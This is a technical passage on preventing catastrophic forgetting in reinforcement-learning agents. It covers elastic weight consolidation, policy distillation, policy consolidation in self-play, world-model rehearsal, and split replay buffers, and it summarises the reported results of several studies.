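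new total = γ × old total + Fisher values for the latest task

where γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a task's contribution falls to 35% after ten more tasks. The network therefore forgets old tasks gradually to make room for new ones.

This version also anchors the springs at the latest weights instead of the weights from the end of each task. If the robot has already lost some of its skill at doors, the springs hold it at that lower level. Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge that moving the anchor makes the network worse at remembering older tasks.

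Their full method uses two networks to separate learning from storage. The first learns the new task without any penalty and can use features from the second, which stays frozen. Once the first has finished, the second is trained to copy it, while the springs protect the second network's existing skills. The second network can still run out of capacity.

### Distillation

The copying step is called *distillation*. A student network sees the same observations as a teacher network and learns to choose actions with the same probabilities. For one observation, a common loss is

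sum over actions a of T(a) × ln(T(a) / S(a))

where T(a) and S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to action a. If the old robot turns left 90% of the time at a certain door and the new one does so 60% of the time, the loss is 0.23. It falls to zero when the probabilities match.

To preserve the door skill, engineers could save the checkpoint that passed the doors, store some of its observations, and add this loss to the robot's training on obstacles. The weights can then change freely as long as the robot's actions on the stored cases stay the same. However, the loss doesn't directly protect cases that weren't stored, and the robot may copy the checkpoint's mistakes.

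*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) used this approach to combine ten Atari agents into one network, which averaged 89.3% of its teachers' scores. Its results ranged from 32% of the teacher's score on Space Invaders to 155% on Seaquest. The combined network was four times as large as each teacher's, and the experimenters gave it the identity of the game being played. Engineers could merge a door specialist and an obstacle specialist in the same way, provided the merged network can recognise each situation.

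A student's score also depends on what it copies from the teacher. The teachers predicted a value for each action, and the gaps between these values were often tiny even when the choice of action was important. On Breakout, students that copied the raw values reached 34% of the teacher's score. Students that copied only the best action reached 78%, and those that copied probabilities calculated from the values reached 95%.

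### Policy consolidation in self-play

Elastic weight consolidation requires known boundaries between tasks, but in self-play the opponent changes continuously. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019), in *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this requirement by consolidating throughout training. They use a chain of eight networks. The first determines the agent's actions, and the other seven are hidden, each changing more slowly than the one before it.

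Training penalises each network for moving away from its own previous policy and from the policies of its neighbours in the chain. In the standard setup, the penalty for changing its own policy quadruples with each step along the chain, so it is 4⁷ = 16,384 times as strong for the last network as for the first. Recent behaviour passes down the chain, while the later networks pull the first one back towards older behaviour.

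The researchers tested the method in a sumo contest between two simulated four-legged robots. Each agent trained only against its latest version, but the researchers saved earlier versions for testing. The comparison agents used forms of *proximal policy optimisation*, a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

| Limit on policy changes | Final agent against its own past versions | Strength compared with policy consolidation |
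|---|---|---|
| Policy consolidation | Beat almost all, narrowly lost to a few recent ones | – |
| Weak fixed penalty | Lost to many | Weaker by the end |
| Strong fixed penalty | Little sign of forgetting | Weaker throughout |
| Penalty adjusted during training | Lost to many | Slightly weaker by the end |
| Hard cap on changes | Results varied sharply | Weaker by the end |

A strong fixed penalty also prevented most losses to past versions, but it produced weaker agents. Policy consolidation produced strong agents that retained their old skills. It started slowly, though, and some comparison agents were stronger early in training. Kaplanis and colleagues suggest that the hidden networks, which all begin as copies of the untrained policy, hold the agent back at first.

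The experiment had only three policy consolidation runs and didn't include an agent trained against past opponents, the usual remedy, so it doesn't show whether eight networks work better than a store of old checkpoints. It also didn't test agents against a newly trained best response, so an agent that beat its own history might still have been easy to exploit.

The results don't distinguish forgetting from cycling either, because the method may reduce both. It pulls the policy towards older ones, which could damp cycles much as the reference-policy penalty described earlier does.

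Engineers who want to recover an old policy still have to save a checkpoint, because the hidden networks are not backups. When Kaplanis and colleagues trained an agent alternately on two walking tasks, even the slowest network quickly got worse at one task when practice on the other began.

### Agents that remember the rewards but lose the behaviour

Some agents learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. In DreamerV3, a widely used example, an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* estimates future reward. Both learn from imagined play generated by the world model. A replay buffer of real experience keeps the world model accurate and might also help preserve old behaviour.

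*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) tested this on four small grid puzzles, learned in sequence. The agent had to use a key, find a way through walls, avoid lava and move between rooms. Its buffer kept all past experience, but in all three runs its final score on the wall-crossing puzzle was between 0.25 and 0.51, below the pass mark of 0.6. Its scores on the other three puzzles stayed above the mark, so the evidence that behaviour decays comes mainly from one puzzle.

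The rest of the agent still held the information it needed for that puzzle. The world model distinguished rewarded moments from unrewarded ones as well as it did right after the agent learned the puzzle, and the critic's estimates for old situations stayed high. Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the actor on imagined play, without new practice in the puzzle. Reinforcement learning did not reliably restore the skill in any of the three runs. Supervised learning, in which the actor imitated the best quarter of its imagined attempts, restored it in all three, with final scores of 0.85 to 0.92.

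In Nijjer's work, the critic's value estimates stayed high while the agent's behaviour got worse. Positive value loss would miss this kind of relapse in a level replay buffer. However, this critic was trained differently from the agents in the level replay experiments.

Nijjer also used this imitation to prevent forgetting. After every 2,000 steps on a new puzzle, the actor rehearsed each earlier one in imagination. All three runs then passed all four puzzles, and three longer runs passed all puzzles in a sequence of eight. Rehearsal added about 15% to the computation with four puzzles, and it adds more with each new puzzle.

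Agents that imitated successful episodes from the buffer instead of imagined attempts also passed all four puzzles in every run, though they averaged 0.68 on the wall-crossing puzzle, compared with 0.82 for imagined rehearsal. Imagined rehearsal also introduced a new problem because the original scoring rule counted rewards predicted after an attempt had ended. As a result, 10% to 38% of the attempts the actor copied on the lava puzzle ended in lava. A corrected rule excluded anything after the end of an attempt and ranked attempts that achieved a reward above those that did not.

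Nijjer worked alone on one workstation and used very small, simple grid worlds, a world model with 17 million weights and three runs per experiment. The puzzles came in a fixed order, with no opponent or adversarial teacher.

### ARROW's split buffer

Nijjer's buffer could grow without limit. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) instead studies what a DreamerV3 agent should keep when storage is limited. An ordinary buffer stores only the latest observations. ARROW splits the same space evenly between recent observations and a random sample of the agent's whole history.

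The researchers trained agents on six Atari games in sequence, and separately on six versions of the platform game CoinRun that differed mainly in appearance. They measured forgetting as the score on a game just after training on it minus the score on that game at the end of the sequence, averaged over the games. A score of 0 means random play, and 1 means ARROW's score when trained on that game alone. The table gives median forgetting over five runs.

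| Tasks | ARROW | DreamerV3 with an ordinary buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, original order | 0.12 | 2.26 |
| Atari, reversed order | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| CoinRun, original order | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| CoinRun, reversed order | −0.06 | 0.34 |

The 2.26 is possible because DreamerV3 scored far above the reference level on some games before losing the skill. At the end of that sequence, it averaged about 0, compared with 0.55 for ARROW.

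The ordinary buffer held about a third as many observations as the agent collected on each game, so the old game's data would have disappeared early in training on the next. By the end, the long-term half of ARROW's buffer would have held only about 3% of the observations from each game. This small random sample was apparently enough to preserve much of the skill, but each game's share shrinks as more games are added.

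Retaining old skills slowed new learning. On the Atari games in their original order, raising the long-term share of the buffer from 25% to 75% reduced forgetting from 0.34 to 0.02. But it also lowered the agent's scores while it was learning each new game, from 9% below those of an agent trained on that game alone to 47% below.

ARROW's results are compatible with Nijjer's. An agent that loses its old data can forget both its world model and its behaviour, and ARROW addresses that loss of data. ARROW's tests measured only game scores, so they don't show whether the remaining forgetting was in the world model or the actor.

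### Large pretrained models

Some pretrained networks may need less protection. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train large pretrained robot-control models on a sequence of tasks, and forgetting stayed below 2%. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that pretrained robot models forgot much less than small networks trained from scratch and needed only a small replay buffer to limit forgetting.

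Neither result involved an opponent looking for weaknesses. DACE's language model was also pretrained, yet when it was trained without replay, the oldest archived attacks worked best against it. I would therefore measure forgetting in a large model before adding protection, but I wouldn't assume that pretraining had prevented it.

### Choosing what to preserve

All of these methods can preserve the wrong behaviour. If engineers set the springs or save the teacher while the robot is relapsing, they preserve its failures at doors. Elastic weight consolidation and distillation from a checkpoint need a signal for when to consolidate, and a low failure rate on held-out doors is a better signal than a fixed number of training steps. Policy consolidation needs no such signal, but it consolidates behaviour from good and bad periods of training alike.

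When the opponent can block either side of the door, no single past policy is worth preserving. Springs that hold the robot at "always left" prevent forgetting but leave it 100% exploitable. Distillation can help if the student copies a mixture of checkpoints instead of one, as in fictitious self-play. If half of the teachers always go left and half always go right, the student learns the even mix. The engineers then have to deploy the student without further training, because training against the latest opponent could push it back towards one side.
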